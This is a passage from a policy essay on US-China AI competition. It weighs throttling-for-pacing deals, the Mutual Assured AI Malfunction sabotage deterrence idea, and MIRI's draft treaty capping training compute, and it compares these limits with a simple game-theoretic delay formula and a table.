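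Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. A preview of the summit, Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), lists support for super intelligence and digital innovation among its themes, and Stan reports that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Most of the unresolved issues between the two leaders concern trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

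### Trading throttling for pacing

In his call for pacing, Amodei asked China to slow down while the United States kept advanced chips from it, and Beijing dismissed the call. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to obtain a deal in which both countries slow down.

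China would have an incentive to join in order to escape the throttling. In the earlier payoff model, a credible threat of throttling lowers China's expected payoff from racing alone. If that payoff fell from 5 to 2, below the 3 that each side gets from joint restraint, China would have no reason to cheat if it trusted the United States to hold back too. But throttling also makes racing alone more attractive to the United States, because a weakened rival is easier to beat. China would therefore want assurance that the United States would not keep both its own pace and its controls after China slowed down.

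A mutual slowdown would not by itself move China out of second place. If both countries halved their pace, an American lead worth seven months of normal progress would stay the same. Japan's departure from the naval limits of 1922 suggests that agreements that fix a ratio between rivals are fragile. A common ceiling would let China catch up before both countries stopped, but American officials who regard the lead as vital would resist it.

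Washington could learn something about China's computing capacity from chip licenses but little about how Chinese developers used it, so the deal would still need inspections. Either country could punish cheating by the other: the United States by restoring its controls, and China by restricting exports of rare earths, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs. Both penalties would work slowly, because neither would disable chips already in use.

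The main weakness is that the threat may not frighten China enough. Chinese companies have bought few H200s, and Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators agree more restrictions will only push the country toward self-sufficiency. The commentators may be too confident, since Huawei is far behind Nvidia and Chinese companies still smuggle and rent American chips. Cutting off access to rented chips should therefore hurt China more than refusing to sell it H200s.

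However, Washington began to cut off rented computing on 16 November, and neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's suggests that it asked for pacing in return. Once the controls are in place, the United States can only offer to remove them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, objected to that kind of bargain in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), saying that strong chip controls "should not be up for negotiation".

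### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on a different threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would have reason to stop a state's superintelligence project, because the state could use sole control of the technology to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

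Rivals could start by spying on a state's superintelligence project and secretly degrading its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. A government that expected this would gain little by trying to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

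This arrangement needs no treaty or inspectors. Each government holds back to protect its own projects, watches the other through its intelligence services, and responds to a breach with sabotage. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, and that data centers be built far from cities.

The trigger for sabotage is much harder to detect than the trigger for nuclear retaliation, which is an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and the evidence may be hidden inside a company. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic had not released its best model. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion may start a war between nuclear powers over an ordinary training run.

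Fear of sabotage would also encourage both countries to hide and scatter their data centers, which would make any later agreement harder to verify. The threat would not slow AI development until a project came close to provoking sabotage, so it is mainly a way to prevent one side from breaking out at the end of a race.

### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organization that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, wrote the 2025 draft treaty that would move most AI chips into declared sites. This rule would apply to any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 5,000 times that capacity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitored those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The treaty would also ban research that advanced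 AI toward superintelligence or made the limits harder to verify, but people could keep using existing models.

Each country would join the treaty because it feared a disaster and could stop without the other overtaking it. Inspectors would track chips and check how their owners used them, with help from intelligence services and whistleblowers. A party that found a dangerous violation could impose sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage or attack the project. The treaty therefore ultimately relies on much the same threat as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal, but a numerical limit and inspections would give governments a better idea of whether anyone had broken the rules.

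The cap is strict, at a hundredth of 10²⁶ operations, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. But it would weaken if research continued in secret. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a present-day 10²⁶ model under the cap in about 6.6 years, or in two years if the compute needed fell tenfold annually. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research as well, although research is much harder for inspectors to monitor than chips.

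The larger obstacle is that both governments would have to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. MIRI acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. Trump's opposition to "robust regulation" and the modest results of the 2026 summits support that judgment.

### Three kinds of limit compared

A US-only slowdown, a cap on both countries and a ban on one military use differ in how much they tempt a state to cheat and how badly they expose a state that complies. The earlier condition for lasting restraint can be solved for k, the longest delay between a breach and an effective response that a limit can survive:

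**k ≤ ln[(T−R)/(T−P)] / ln d**

Suppose each period lasts three months and governments value a payoff one period away at 95 percent of the same payoff today, so d = 0.95. The payoffs below are illustrative. A US-only slowdown has no agreement to break, so the American lead limits how long it can last.

| Limit | Gain from breakout | Cost of being left behind | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
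| US works at half pace, China at normal pace | None for China, which has accepted no limit | High once the lead is gone | 14 months with a seven-month lead |
| Bilateral cap: R = 3, P = 1, T = 9 | High | High, especially for China | About 17 months |
| The same cap if a lead is decisive: T = 20 | Very high | Very high | 6.5 months |
| Ban on major operations without a human: R = 3, P = 2, T = 3.5 | Low | Low in peacetime | Over five years |

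The 14 months for a US-only slowdown include the time needed to reverse it. If American officials took two months to notice that the lead was shrinking too fast and developers took four more to return to full speed, the United States would lose another three months of its lead in the meantime. For developers to return to full speed before China caught up, officials would have to notice the problem within ten months of the start of the slowdown. The advantage of a US-only slowdown is that Washington could end it without breaking a promise or waiting for inspectors.

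A bilateral cap could last longer, but the two countries would face different dangers. Suppose both agreed to work at half pace and one secretly kept its normal pace. China would need 14 months of cheating to erase a seven-month American lead, while the United States could double its lead to 14 months in the same time. China therefore has more to fear from slow detection, while American officials worry more about losing the lead. A ceiling that let China catch up would reduce China's risk but eliminate the lead that protects the United States.

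A cap's survival would depend on what it covered. Satellites might reveal a new data center within 17 months because it takes so long to build, but they would not reveal a better training method. If officials thought a short lead could decide the contest, even a seven-month delay would be too long.

The military ban can survive the worst monitoring, which matters because a state could remove the human from its command system by changing software. In peacetime neither side gains much from doing so, and both have reason to fear a war that starts by accident. But states also gave up little by following the rules on submarines and poison gas until a war made the banned methods valuable. If machines making their own decisions could win battles, T might rise from 3.5 to 6. The ban would then survive a delay of only about 17 months, which is longer than many wars last.
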